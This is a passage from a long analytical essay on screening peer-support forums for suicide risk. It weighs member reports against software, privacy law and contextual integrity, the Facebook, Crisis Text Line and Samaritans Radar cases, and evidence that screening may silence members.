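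Members also raised the alarm openly on the forum that Perry and colleagues studied, but the moderators who responded were professionals. Paid staff can answer more reliably than volunteers who check the forum between other commitments, though the staff interviewed for *I Want to Be Stepping in More* could do little except refer people elsewhere.

| Community | What a worried member does | Who looks at it first | What the person receives |
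|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Files an anonymous report | Apparently nobody | An automatic message with crisis resources |
| TalkLife | Files a report | Trained moderators | Possibly a message and local crisis services |
| Lex | Files a report and explains the worry | Staff, who review reports daily | Contact from staff |
| Overwatch | Suggests the support channel openly | The person, who decides whether to go | A conversation with a volunteer |
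| Forum studied by Perry and colleagues | Replies and tags a moderator | A professional moderator | A public reply, and often a private email |

Some moderators in the discussions that Tabassum and colleagues read had resigned because moderating was damaging their mental health. Others couldn't get help when they needed it. A moderator in Germany, worried about a user at risk in the United States, believed that the German authorities could do nothing. Another, on a mental health forum, reported a user to Reddit for encouraging members to harm themselves and had received no reply after 72 hours.

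### Whose judgement is better

Members' main advantage is that they understand context. Some text-analysis software treats swearing as a sign of negative feelings, but Colder Carras and colleagues point out that trash talk may be part of the fun among male veterans who play games, which a regular member would know. Users of Samaritans Radar complained that the app mostly flagged jokes.

But a stranger who sees a single post may have no more information than the software does. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance's *Responding to suicidal content online* (2021) warns readers that they lack context and cannot see or hear the writer, and that the way people describe their feelings doesn't always match how distressed they are. It advises them to take every post about suicide seriously. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to reply, but a member who reported every such post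 would produce many false positives.

Inexperience also matters. Slate describes a 2012 comparison of replies in an Israeli online support group. Ordinary members were good at sympathy and encouragement, while trained volunteers combined emotional support with replies meant to help the person change. This fits what Laura saw on r/SuicideWatch, where good intentions weren't enough, though the comparison didn't measure how well either group recognises danger.

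Fear can also lead a member to report someone when a reply would have been kinder. A man who used r/SuicideWatch told the magazine that hotlines seemed to exist so that people could tell you to call one "rather than deal with the person". Even a sincere report on Reddit can give the same impression, because the reporter never has to speak to the person.

Members may report someone because of a grudge, whereas software applies the same threshold to every post. But software also repeats its mistakes, so if it misinterprets a dialect, the error affects everyone who writes in it. Members' mistakes vary more, and a second reader may catch them. No study covered here compares members and software on the same posts, so we can't tell whose flags are more often correct in ordinary use.

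Malice makes the precision of members' reports much less predictable. If about half of a program's flags are correct this month, about half will probably be correct next month, as long as the community stays the same. The precision of members' reports can fall sharply overnight if one angry person files false reports.

### What a human check changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of a forum sincerely report 100 people a month and are right about 50 of them. Then one troll writes a program that files 1,000 false reports. A moderator who reads the posts dismisses 99 percent of the troll's reports, because most of them flag comments on unrelated topics such as sharks. The moderator also dismisses 90 percent of the honest mistakes and wrongly dismisses 10 percent of the correct reports.

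| | Correct reports | Honest mistakes | Malicious reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month, no check | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Month of the attack, no check | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Month of the attack, after a check | 45 | 5 | 10 | 75% |

The check spares 990 of the troll's targets an insulting message, but five people at risk also get no message. It also removes much of the reason for the attack, because trolls gain less if their reports rarely lead to a message.

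Somebody still has to read all 1,100 posts, though. The troll can no longer easily insult members but can still exhaust the moderators with false reports, as harassers already do on Reddit. The false reports might also delay responses to the 50 correct ones for days. This is the best argument for Reddit's design, which gives a person in danger a phone number at once, without any work by a volunteer.

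Besides filtering reports, a moderator who has read the post can write to the person who posted it, under a username, mention the post and listen to the answer. The moderator can also recognise a report that comes from a feud, provided the operator reveals who filed it or at least marks accounts with a history of false reports. Many moderators in the study wanted something like these marks, which would hold people who abuse reporting to account without exposing honest reporters.

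Software could take over part of the checking. Even a mediocre program should be able to classify a comment about sharks as non-suicidal and move the report to the bottom of the queue in seconds. It shouldn't delete the report, since a friend may have flagged an innocent-looking comment because of something the person said elsewhere.

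## Privacy and people who are already in care

A correct flag is harder for a moderator to handle than a troll's report when the member's therapist already knows about the danger. Ruch warned that people in professional care may want privacy, and about half of American adults with serious thoughts of suicide get some treatment.

### A member with a therapist and a safety plan

Nadia, an invented member of a peer-support forum, has had suicidal thoughts for most of her adult life. She sees a therapist every two weeks. Together they have written a safety plan, a short document that lists her warning signs, what helps and whom to call. The therapist asks about suicide at every session, and Nadia is tired of answering. One night she writes on the forum that she would be happy not to wake up, and that she has felt this way since she was 19. She hopes somebody will write back "me too".

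Flagging this post would be correct, since Nadia has passive suicidal ideation, but most of the usual responses would duplicate care she already has. Her safety plan already lists the helplines. A moderator might urge her to see a professional, but she saw one on Tuesday. If the moderator asks about plans and past attempts, she gets another assessment, this time from someone who doesn't know her history.

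The flag could still help. Her therapist sees her for perhaps two hours a month, while the forum is open at three in the morning. If tonight is much worse than usual, other members or a moderator may be the only people who can notice. The simplest way to find out is to ask her whether tonight is different, a question she didn't answer on Tuesday.

The worst damage could happen outside the forum. If her employer learned of the flag, a manager might quietly pass her over for promotion. Her mother, who may know nothing about the therapist, might start phoning every evening. American law stops most health insurers from rejecting people for an existing condition, but life and disability insurers can still take mental health into account. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, Boyd (2022) recalls that the service's board considered billing insurers and saw that "what insurers really want is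 our data". Many other groups offered to buy the data outright, and the board refused.

Even telling Nadia's therapist could do harm. Mason Marks (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, warns that doctors may act on a prediction they don't believe, for fear of a malpractice claim if the patient later attempts suicide. A high-risk label might also lead a doctor to withhold painkillers a patient needs. Marks presents these as risks and doesn't measure how often they occur. Nadia's therapist has also spent two years persuading her that she can speak freely, and one phone call from a moderator could undo much of that progress.

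Supporters of screening can reply that being in treatment doesn't guarantee safety. Two participants in the Affinity trial attempted suicide while they were in treatment, and Marks notes that the risk is higher just after people enter or leave hospital. Patients also keep things from their therapists. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* cites a review estimating that only 46.3 percent of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them. The forum also can't check whether Nadia has a therapist. If moderators exempted everyone who mentioned a therapist, people who wanted to avoid an intervention would soon learn to mention one.

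A forum also shouldn't assume that most members resemble Nadia. In *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”*, Trujillo (2025) reports that about two-thirds of respondents to Crisis Text Line's optional survey had no access to professional mental health support.

Being in care shouldn't exempt anyone from a moderator's attention, but it can change what the moderator says. Believing Nadia carries little risk when the choice is between mild responses, because she can still see the helplines and answer a question about tonight. In an apparent emergency, having a therapist shouldn't change the response. A forum could also let members leave moderators a note in advance. Nadia's might read, "I often write like this. Ask if tonight is different. If I say yes, tell me to ring my sister."

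### Information and the setting it came from

Nadia has told thousands of strangers something she wouldn't tell her manager. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that privacy is intact as long as people pass information on in ways that fit the norms of the setting where someone shared it. This explains Nadia's choice better than equating privacy with secrecy, which would make her seem inconsistent.

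In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes each norm by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as "in confidence". Nadia wrote about her own suicidal thoughts to other members on the understanding that they would answer as peers. If a moderator forwards the post to her employer, the recipient and the terms change. That violates her privacy even if the employer could have found the post with a search engine.

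Nissenbaum's argument about street cameras partly applies to the use of public posts, which people often defend by saying that anyone could have read them anyway. She answers the same defence of cameras by pointing out that people can see a passer-by who looks at them, but can't see who is watching through a camera. The comparison is imperfect because most forum users also read unseen, though they don't usually score every member and keep the results.

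Nissenbaum (2015) argues in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* that a "context" should mean a part of social life, such as health care or education, rather than a technology. A public forum, a closed group and an anonymous chat can therefore all belong to the context of peer support, even though they differ in who reads the messages and on what terms.

| Setting | Who the member expects will read it | A use that probably fits | A use that probably doesn't |
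|---|---|---|---|
| Public forum | Members, moderators and passing strangers | Software moves the post up the moderators' queue | A company scores the posts of job applicants |
| Closed group | People whom the moderators admitted | A worried member tags a moderator | The moderator tells the writer's sister |
| Anonymous chat | The few people present at the time | The moderator asks whether the user is safe | The operator keeps the transcript and later works out who wrote it |

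The idea is less helpful with involuntary rescue, because people disagree about what peer support is for. Nissenbaum defines a context by its purposes and admits that people often dispute them. For instance, some think doctors should respect whatever patients choose, while others think doctors should steer them. Giving Nadia's IP address to an ambulance service may fit the norms of a forum that exists to keep its members alive, but not those of a forum that exists so that people can talk without anyone assessing them.

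A forum also can't simply borrow the norms of medicine. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) argues that companies breach the norms of therapy when they share people's conversations with mental health chatbots with commercial firms, without meaningful consent. Forum members aren't therapists and often retell each other's stories, but they would probably still be shocked to find those stories in an insurer's files.

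### Inferring what a member has not said

Software that moves Nadia's post up a queue uses something she chose to say, but software can also estimate a risk that a person has never mentioned. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation* compares 500 Reddit users who went on to post in r/SuicideWatch with 500 who had never taken part in a mental health community. The software picked the right group 86 percent of the time from a user's own earlier posts. Adding posts by the most prominent people in that user's network raised accuracy to 95 percent, while adding posts by unconnected users instead lowered it to 68 percent.

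These results are weaker than they look. Half the people in the study belonged to the at-risk group. At the base rate in Ruch's test, the same error rates would make only about 4 percent of flags correct. The comparison group had also avoided every mental health community, so telling the two groups apart was easier than telling Nadia apart from other members of her forum would be. People first posted in r/SuicideWatch an average of only a day and a half after their last post elsewhere, which leaves little time for an early warning.

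The privacy problem would remain even if the software were perfect. Nadia can choose not to write about suicide, but she has no control over her friends' posts, which this study relied on heavily for its predictions. If she opts out, an operator that respects her choice must also stop using her friends' posts to assess her. The researchers warn that others could use such methods for targeted advertising or to profile vulnerable people.

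Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that cover raw information are good enough for what analysts infer from it. For suicide-risk screening, they don't seem to be. Someone who posts about exams and bad sleep expects readers to learn about those things, but a suicide-risk score based on those posts is health information. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Considerations for Using AI to Predict Suicide Risk* compares this kind of screening in a hospital to a doctor secretly testing a routine blood sample for genetic cancer risk. Even if the result is correct and useful, the patient may stop trusting the doctor.

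The best argument for inference is that software that reads only disclosures will miss everyone who doesn't disclose. A forum can offer those people support without guessing who they are, for example through a weekly thread where a moderator asks how everyone is coping.

### Medical and social suicide prediction

HIPAA, a US federal health-privacy law, covers organisations such as hospitals and health insurers, but not most forums. It normally doesn't protect Nadia's sentence about not waking up if she posts it on a forum, though it usually would if her therapist entered it in an American clinic's records.

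Marks uses this gap to distinguish two kinds of suicide prediction. In medical prediction, hospitals and researchers analyse patient records. They must follow HIPAA and have their research reviewed by ethics boards, and they usually publish their methods. In social prediction, companies analyse what people post, search for or buy. They generally have none of these duties, and many treat their methods as trade secrets. In 2019, medical prediction was mostly experimental, but companies were already using social prediction to send police to people's homes.

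An early draft of the article *Artificial Intelligence Based Suicide Prediction* describes a medical programme that did affect patients, REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced nationwide in 2017. Each month, software uses medical records to rank veterans by suicide risk and alerts clinicians to the top 0.1 percent. The clinician usually phones to ask whether the veteran would like more support, and the veteran can say no. For someone like Nadia, this is much better than being flagged by a forum, because the caller already has her history and must keep it confidential.

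The contrast makes medicine look slightly better than it is, since patients may not know that a hospital screens their records. It also needs updating to reflect two developments in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, ordered the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health data with advertisers after promising not to. Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act, whose definition of health data includes health information that software infers from other data. But the commission has limited power over non-profits, so a forum's duties depend heavily on who runs it and where its members live.

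### European law on inferred health data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health information no matter who holds it. Article 9 prohibits organisations from using it unless an exception applies, most obviously explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish their partners' names. It held that information that indirectly reveals something sensitive, in that case sexual orientation, gets the same protection. A suicide-risk score is therefore very probably health data, even if the member wrote only about exams. A pseudonym doesn't change this if the operator can link the account to a person.

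Another exception allows an organisation to use health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. If Nadia writes that she has begun an attempt and then stops answering, this exception probably lets the operator give her IP address to an ambulance service. It is a poor basis for screening every member every day, because most members can consent or refuse when asked. The exception is harder to apply when a member is conscious and refuses help but may be too distressed to decide.

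An operator might instead rely on the exception for information that people have manifestly made public. That could cover Nadia's post on an open forum, but hardly a score she has never seen. British law also has an exception for safeguarding children, and adults who can't protect themselves, when asking for consent would undermine the protection. This exception would more easily justify a call about one 15-year-old than software that scores everybody.

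### Facebook's programme

Facebook's programme is the largest precedent for screening outside medicine. According to Marks, the company announced in March 2017 that it would use software to look for suicidal intent in posts and comments, after dozens of people had broadcast suicide attempts on its live video service. The programme had led to more than 100 wellness checks by that November and at least 3,500 about a year later. In a wellness check, police or other responders visit someone at home.

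Facebook didn't publish its results or detailed methods, and it could choose whether its internal ethics board reviewed a project. A spokesperson told Marks that the company usually didn't learn how a wellness check had turned out, because responders kept that confidential. This confidentiality is good for the person visited, but it also means Facebook probably couldn't say how many of the 3,500 visits had helped. The company also declined to give Marks details of its quality checks.

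Facebook says it never shares suicide predictions with advertisers or data brokers. Privacy International's *Technology companies and medical providers experiment with suicide prediction* notes that users might doubt this because the company told advertisers in 2017 that it could identify teenagers who felt "worthless".

When Facebook expanded the programme to most of the world, it left out the EU. Celedonia and colleagues say the EU banned the software because the GDPR requires specific consent. "Banned" seems too strong, since by Marks's account Facebook made the exception itself, presumably to avoid breaking the law. In November 2020 the company extended part of the system to Europe. Software could now hide or remove posts there, which protects other users from distressing content. But the company said it wouldn't pass the posts to staff who could contact emergency services, the part of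 the system meant to help the person posting, because of data-protection concerns.

Most public detail about the programme dates from 2020 or earlier, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, may run it differently today. The main lesson for a peer-support community is probably that Facebook could send police to thousands of homes because most people use it under their own names, whereas many people join a support forum because they don't have to use theirs.

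### Crisis Text Line and Loris

A service can also misuse what people tell it even if it never identifies them. Crisis Text Line is a helpline rather than a peer-support community, but it holds the same kind of messages. Its dealings with the company Loris.ai are unusually well documented.

Boyd, a founding board member, explains that volunteers often said their training was useful at work. The service's founder proposed a separate business, Loris, that would sell similar training to companies. The board agreed, kept a significant share in Loris and gave it controlled access to conversations after the service had removed identifying details. Some directors hoped Loris would bring in income. Boyd hoped that if more people learned to handle a crisis, fewer would need a crisis line, but now writes about agreeing to the arrangement, "Knowing what I know now, I would not have."

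The service was prouder of the deal at the time, although it had promised never to share data commercially. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes the service's blog post about Loris, in which it asked why a charity should sell T-shirts "when you can sell the thing your organization does best".

When Crisis Text Line's sharing of conversation data with an AI company became a scandal in January 2022, its main defence was that the data was anonymous. Its statement *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* says that it doesn't sell or share personally identifiable data with any company. The statement also quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, which had once called Crisis Text Line "a model steward of personal data". The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) reports EPIC's reply that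 the praise came from a 2018 letter about sharing data with academics and was based on a discussion rather than a technical review. EPIC (2022) argued that commercial use of crisis conversations is unethical however carefully they are anonymised.

Nissenbaum's five-part test supports EPIC. Removing names changes only one part, whom the information is about. People had written to a volunteer for help in a crisis, and a company received their messages to build a product. By the same test, some uses without explicit consent seem acceptable. The service also analyses messages to train its counsellors and to decide whom to answer first when it is busy, which at least helps people who text in later. Boyd thinks it would be unethical not to do this, though the signals used in the analysis can be biased.

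Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) announced on 31 January that the service had stopped sharing data with Loris and had asked Loris to delete what it held, which Loris hadn't accessed since the beginning of 2020. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that a similar British helpline, which used the same software, had been assured that Loris never got its data. Crisis Text Line's chief executive, Trujillo, wrote in 2025 that the service had required Loris to return or delete all the data and had made no money from the deal. None of these accounts describes a texter being identified, but all of them rely on the service's word that the data is gone.

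People who text the service can have their conversations deleted by texting DELETE. A forum could easily offer the same option, though it would help only those who know about it. Deleting a conversation probably can't remove it from software that a company has already trained on it.

### Anonymity and rescue

An employer, an insurer or a hacker could identify Nadia from the same information a moderator would need to send her an ambulance. ReachOut could expose its users or send someone to help them, but Supportiv can do neither because it collects none of this information.

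Operators can make this conflict less severe by limiting what they keep and who can see it. Marks's draft proposes that companies protect suicide predictions to a standard like HIPAA's, never share them with third parties or use them for advertising, and let people delete their information. These limits needn't prevent an emergency call, since HIPAA itself allows a clinic to disclose information to avert a serious and imminent threat. A forum could add some of its own:

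- Delete risk scores after a month, and never show them on a member's profile.
- Score only posts in the parts of the forum where members discuss suicide.
- Store IP addresses separately from posts, and require two moderators to agree before anyone looks one up.
- Tell the member afterwards that somebody looked, and why.
- Let members leave the name of a person to call, in a sealed record that moderators open only in an emergency.

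Each limit has a drawback. If the forum deletes scores after a month, it will be harder to find out how often they were wrong. A rule that requires two moderators may cause a delay at three in the morning, when only one is awake. The sealed record is the most promising limit for people already in care, because Nadia could name her sister or her therapist, which would make a police visit less likely. It doesn't protect a newcomer who has left no name and hides their location, and the moderators can only keep writing to them.

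## Trust, silence and members who leave

A forum's promise to delete risk scores after a month reassures only members who believe it. Ruch predicted that unwelcome screening would destroy trust and make people leave. Members who no longer trust the moderators can also stay but stop mentioning suicide, or discuss it somewhere with less supervision.

An operator could easily mistake a member's silence for a sign of recovery. A member who stops posting may have recovered, moved to another forum under a new name, or died. Someone who still chats every evening but no longer writes about wanting to die looks much like someone who is getting better.

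None of the studies covered here counted how many members left before and after a community began screening for suicide risk. The evidence consists of one well-documented protest, some interviews, and surveys that mostly reached people who had stayed.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 the helpline charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free app for Twitter. Once someone signed up, the app searched tweets from the accounts they followed for worrying phrases. The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears* gives "help me" and "hate myself" as examples. When the app found such a phrase, it emailed the tweet to the user with a link to advice on offering support. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to see a friend's tweet they might have missed.

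By its own account, Samaritans never notified the people its Radar app monitored or asked for their consent. People who knew about Radar could opt out, but they had to send the suicide charity a direct message to do so, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*.

More than 1,200 people signed a petition asking Twitter to suspend the Radar app. Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch. A week later, Samaritans apologised and said it had learned that it must consult more widely. It closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

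The protest shows that people can object to screening even when it reveals nothing new. Followers could already read every tweet that Radar sent them, but critics objected to software picking out signs of distress and alerting others, who might include bullies. The Drum's *Samaritans suspends controversial Radar app* (2014) reports that some users also believed Samaritans itself received the alerts, which the charity denied. An operator therefore has to consider what members believe its software does as well as what it does.

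Many of the most serious complaints came from Twitter users in the mental health community, whom Radar was supposed to help. They warned that people would censor their own tweets, which would make Twitter less safe for anyone seeking support there. Prothro adds that if alerts stopped people from posting, friends would lose the chance to notice and get in touch naturally.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people censored themselves or left Twitter because of Radar. A petition measures only objection, and people who complained on Twitter were still using it. Radar also ran for only nine days, on a general social network. Members of a support forum might be more tolerant of monitoring because they came for help, or less so because they have more to hide.

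### Staying and saying less

There is better evidence that people disclose less when someone may act on what they say. Some participants in the Affinity trial probably censored themselves, and some crisis-line callers routinely deny being in danger.

Armies have tested this more directly. In 2008, 1,712 soldiers from an American infantry brigade answered an anonymous survey in addition to their routine health screening after a deployment. They reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal ideation two to four times as often in the survey as in the screening. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, 2012) gave British personnel in Iraq either an anonymous questionnaire or one that asked for contact details. More people reported post-traumatic stress anonymously, but reports of common disorders such as depression and anxiety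 did not differ.

Soldiers have careers to protect, and most forum members write under pseudonyms, so the effect may be smaller on a forum than in the American figures. That difference could shrink if members learned that the operator might trace them.

Anonymity matters to forum members. *Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums* (Marshall, 2025) draws on 504 survey responses and 42 interviews from three British forums. About 59 percent of survey respondents felt safe to say anything because nobody knew who they were, and 14 percent disagreed. The survey didn't cover how they would feel if a flag could result in someone coming to their home.

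One interviewee described posting about food while in great distress and getting an email from a moderator that felt like being told off at school. Another could tell from other members' stories how careful they were being, and felt that the forum wasn't fully listening to the group. Judging by the participant code, he is probably the same young man who describes in *Impacts of using peer online forums in mental health* how moderators took down his posts about his sexuality and identity. He concluded at the time that he shouldn't talk about these things in person either, though he has since become more open.

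Haime, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences of moderation, moderators, and moderating by online users*, interviewed 14 people who looked at or posted material about self-harm and suicide. One had written "what is the point?" on a forum. Moderators removed the post and sent information about support, which left the person feeling "like a criminal", especially as worse posts stayed up. Another posted a suicide note in a private Facebook group. The moderators replaced it with a supportive message that named the writer, and many other members responded with concern. The writer could see that the response was kind but felt overwhelmed and guilty.

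Moderators could hardly have ignored a suicide note, but they could have written to the person privately first, without prompting the whole group to respond.

Complaints about moderation also came up on Elefriends, a community run by Mind. In *Qualitative Exploration of the Potential for Adverse Events*, Easton, Diggle and colleagues (2017) searched the written answers in 2,353 survey responses for bad experiences and found them in 197.

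| Type of bad experience | Responses |
|---|---|
| Moderation or site management | 73 |
| Feeling excluded or ignored | 50 |
| Distress caused by other people's posts | 46 |
| Bad interactions with other members | 38 |
| Problems with online relationships | 19 |
| Dwelling on problems together | 1 |
| Other | 3 |

Some responses fall into more than one row. The complaints about moderation were mostly about censorship, and one member said that losing a post made them feel "even more alone than before". Only about 3 percent of all responses contained such a complaint, but more members may have been unhappy with moderation, because the researchers relied on people raising the subject in their answers. The paper is inconsistent about whether there were four surveys or five.

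*Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, conducted in 2022. The 5,294 respondents were 19 years old on average, and 95 percent had a history of self-harm. When asked directly, only 9.9 percent said the restrictions that social networks introduced in 2019 had changed what they posted.

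That suggests most people carry on as before. But the restrictions covered content, and a rule against graphic pictures gives people less reason to hide suicidal thoughts than a system that might call the police. Some of the 9.9 percent may only have stopped posting material that upset others. The researchers recruited through social media and a register of research volunteers, so they probably heard from few people who had given up social media altogether.

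### When supervision helps people talk

*The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (Wadden, August and colleagues, 2020) found that moderation can also have the opposite effect. It studied a mental health chat app whose developers closed an unmoderated version and, eight months later, launched one in which a trained psychology student sat in on every conversation. All the users could see that the moderator was there.

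| | No moderator | Moderator present |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations analysed | 7,079 | 317 |
| Median messages per user in a conversation | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Share of users' messages rated toxic | 5.2% | 1.0% |

Users wrote about twice as much with a moderator present, and used more words associated with anxiety and sadness. Wadden and colleagues suggest that a moderator helped users speak more openly about difficult emotions. That may be right, since people are more likely to admit feeling hopeless if they don't expect a stranger to mock them.

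But the moderators also asked questions, which leads people to write more. Conversations with only two participants were twice as common in the moderated version, so many users had a trained listener to themselves. The study therefore shows the effect of having an attentive listener at least as much as the effect of supervision.

The study can't show whether the change drove anyone away. The developers emailed users of the old version about the new one, and fewer than ten of those who got the email tried it. After eight months, people could have had many reasons for not returning. Anyone who disliked the idea of a moderator could also have stayed away without appearing in the data.

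Marshall's interviewees generally found quick, kind responses from moderators reassuring. One praised a forum where a moderator messages anyone who says they feel unsafe, to check that they're okay. Paid staff on this forum read every post before it appears, so some members feel safe under very close supervision. Across the three forums, 56 percent of survey respondents felt safe posting about their personal experiences and 14 percent did not.

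Several people in Haime and colleagues' study also preferred close moderation. Three regularly used a self-harm support group on Facebook and liked its clear rules and friendly moderators. Two of the three were volunteer moderators there, so they weren't neutral. One of these two was the person who had found the response to their suicide note overwhelming, so someone can dislike a particular intervention and still want close moderation.

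Marchant and colleagues found similarly mixed feelings about the messages some social networks send to tell users that somebody is worried about them. About 66 percent of respondents thought such a message was helpful, and 51 percent thought it could make someone feel isolated, so at least one in six thought both. Only a fifth had seen one, so most were imagining how it would feel. In a separate question, 46 percent said they would be more likely to seek or accept help if they had the option of someone contacting them. An operator could offer members that choice when they join.

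An operator can't infer from any of this how members would react to software that silently scores them. A moderator who joins the conversation can explain a question or apologise for it, but members can't judge the tone of software they never see, and may first learn about it when somebody acts on one of its flags.

### Going elsewhere

The evidence that people move to less supervised places is even weaker. The r/SuicideWatch members who avoid hotlines because they fear an unwanted intervention seem to have made such a move, and they might move again if the forum introduced screening.

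If moderation led members to leave, the harm would depend largely on where they went. Some would find another support group and lose little, while others might end up on a site that encourages suicide. Some of the people Lamont-Mills and colleagues surveyed had used both kinds of site, but the researchers didn't ask whether moderation had led anyone to move from one to the other.

People can also avoid supervision without changing sites. One of Marchant and colleagues' interviewees said that some users misspell words about suicide so their posts escape review. The posts remain visible to everyone else, including people who have tried to filter out the subject. In the survey, 39 percent of respondents had kept a separate account for mental health or recovery from self-harm, though they may have been hiding from classmates rather than moderators.

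A coded post on a forum could be worse than no post. Regular members might understand it, but the software would miss it, and a new moderator might too. The operator would see fewer flags and might think the community had become safer.

People leave support communities for many reasons, so it is hard to attribute any particular departure to screening. One Elefriends member took a break because other people's depression was making their own worse. Others presumably leave because they feel better or because nobody answers them. Some departures are welcome, such as those of people who came to bully others. A fall in membership after screening began would therefore be weak evidence that screening drove members away, unless it could be compared with membership at a similar forum.

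Marshall acknowledges that people who had stopped using the forums, perhaps because they felt unsafe, are missing from the study. This problem affects nearly all the research on trust. If screening drove away everyone who hated it, a survey of the remaining members would show high approval.

### What a departing member loses

In the survey for *Impacts of using peer online forums in mental health*, 58 percent of respondents said they felt less alone because of their forum, while 18 percent said they did not. Forty-seven percent said they felt less isolated, and 21 percent said they did not.

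The effect on symptoms was much smaller. Over 12 weeks, respondents' anxiety scores fell by about a third of a point every six weeks, on a scale that runs to 21, and their depression scores showed no clear change. Someone who left might therefore miss the company badly even if their depression score stayed about the same. However, the study had no comparison group, and only 326 of the original 791 people answered the last survey.

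Members who leave might also miss being useful. About 88 percent of respondents replied to other people's posts at least some of the time. One interviewee felt less useless after helping somebody who had less support, and said it meant "there's still a point in me being here". If a clumsy intervention drove the interviewee away, it could remove one of their reasons for staying alive.

Members who stop posting but keep reading lose less than those who leave. People who read posts that matched their own experience tended to feel less isolated, and some interviewees felt more accepted without ever posting. But only people who post can get advice about their own situation. People who had posted were also more confident about managing their mental health, though perhaps confident people are more willing to post.

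When members leave, those who stay can suffer too. *Turning to online peer forums for suicide and self-harm support* analyses a month of activity on a forum about suicidal thoughts, run by the Australian mental health organisation beyondblue. A small group of experienced members led and sustained most of the supportive conversations, while newcomers usually posted in a crisis. If screening drove away a few of the experienced members, many newcomers might wait longer for a reply.

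### When silence cancels the benefit

A hypothetical forum shows how much silence could matter. It has 10,000 members, of whom 200 are at acute risk of suicide and write about it. Screening software with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent finds 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800. Then the members learn about the software, and a third of those at risk stop writing about suicide.

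| | Nobody goes silent | A third of those at risk go silent |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk members who still disclose | 200 | 133 |
| At-risk members the software finds | 160 | 107 |
| At-risk members who have gone silent | 0 | 67 |
| Wrong flags | 490 | 490 |
| Precision | 25% | 18% |

The software now finds about 107 people instead of 160. It cannot detect the 67 who have stopped posting, and they also lose the replies that other members would have written. The software is as accurate as before, so a test on old posts would not reveal the problem.

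Without screening, moderators and members would still have noticed some of the 200 people, so the 107 that the software finds are not all a gain. If moderators and members would have noticed half, the forum was already reaching 100 people. With screening, they also notice half of the 27 or so who still disclose but whom the software misses, which brings the total to about 120. Screening therefore helps the forum reach about 20 more people, but it also silences 67.

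More generally, let *n* be the share of at-risk members whom people would notice without software, *s* the software's sensitivity, and *q* the share of at-risk members who go silent. If people are equally likely to notice those the software finds and those it misses, screening reaches more at-risk members only when:

(1 − q) × (n + (1 − n) × s) > n

With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the advantage disappears at these levels of silence:

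| Share noticed without software | Share going silent that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 25% | 71% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 75% | 21% |
| 90% | 8% |

A well-staffed forum therefore has more to lose from screening. Before ReachOut introduced triage, its moderators answered about 80 percent of the posts that the software classed as crisis. If they also noticed that share of at-risk members, screening would have reached fewer people overall once about one in six went silent. Some of those replies took hours, though, and the formula doesn't account for speed. A forum that leaves most crisis posts unanswered could lose many more disclosures and still reach more people with screening than without it.

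Even when screening reaches more people, it can do more harm than good. In the example where people would have noticed half of those at risk, the benefits outweigh the harms only if reaching one more member does more than three times as much good as silencing one does harm. If each wrong flag also does a tenth as much harm as silencing a member, reaching one more would have to do nearly six times as much good as silencing one does harm.

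The example assumes that only members at acute risk go silent. If 5 percent of the other 9,800 also stopped confiding in anyone, another 490 people would lose support, and some of them might become suicidal later. Members might instead disclose more, as they may have done in the chat app. If visible, friendly moderators encouraged people to disclose thoughts they would otherwise hide, screening would find more people than the table shows.

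### The missing measurements

Developers routinely report sensitivity and specificity, but the result depends just as much on things that few people have tried to measure.

| Quantity | Evidence from the studies covered here |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | Tests on labelled posts, which may not match a working forum |
| Share of at-risk members whom people already notice | A rough guess from moderators' reply rates at ReachOut |
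| Share who stop disclosing because of screening | No figure for any forum |
| Share who leave or move, and where they go | No figure for any forum |
| Good done by responding to a correct flag | Use of crisis services and short-term mood, but not deaths |
| Harm done by losing peer support | Surveys of people who still have it |
| Harm done by a wrong flag | No direct measurement |

The share of members who go silent depends partly on what a flag can lead to. Members have little reason to hide if they know the worst outcome is a private message, but a strong reason if they expect a police visit. An operator could probably reduce silence more by ruling out involuntary rescue based on a flag alone than by improving its software.

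Operators are best placed to find out because they hold the records, but they may not be looking. NIHR Bristol BRC's *Exploring safe moderation of online suicide and self-harm content* reports that researchers found no evidence that platforms had evaluated how well their self-moderation tools work.

A service with several similar forums could announce and start screening on some of them a few months before the others. It could then compare how often members mention suicide, how many stop posting, and how many begin using coded words. Human readers would have to check samples of posts for coded words, since the software would miss them. If disclosures fell sharply only on the forums that started first, screening would be the likely cause.

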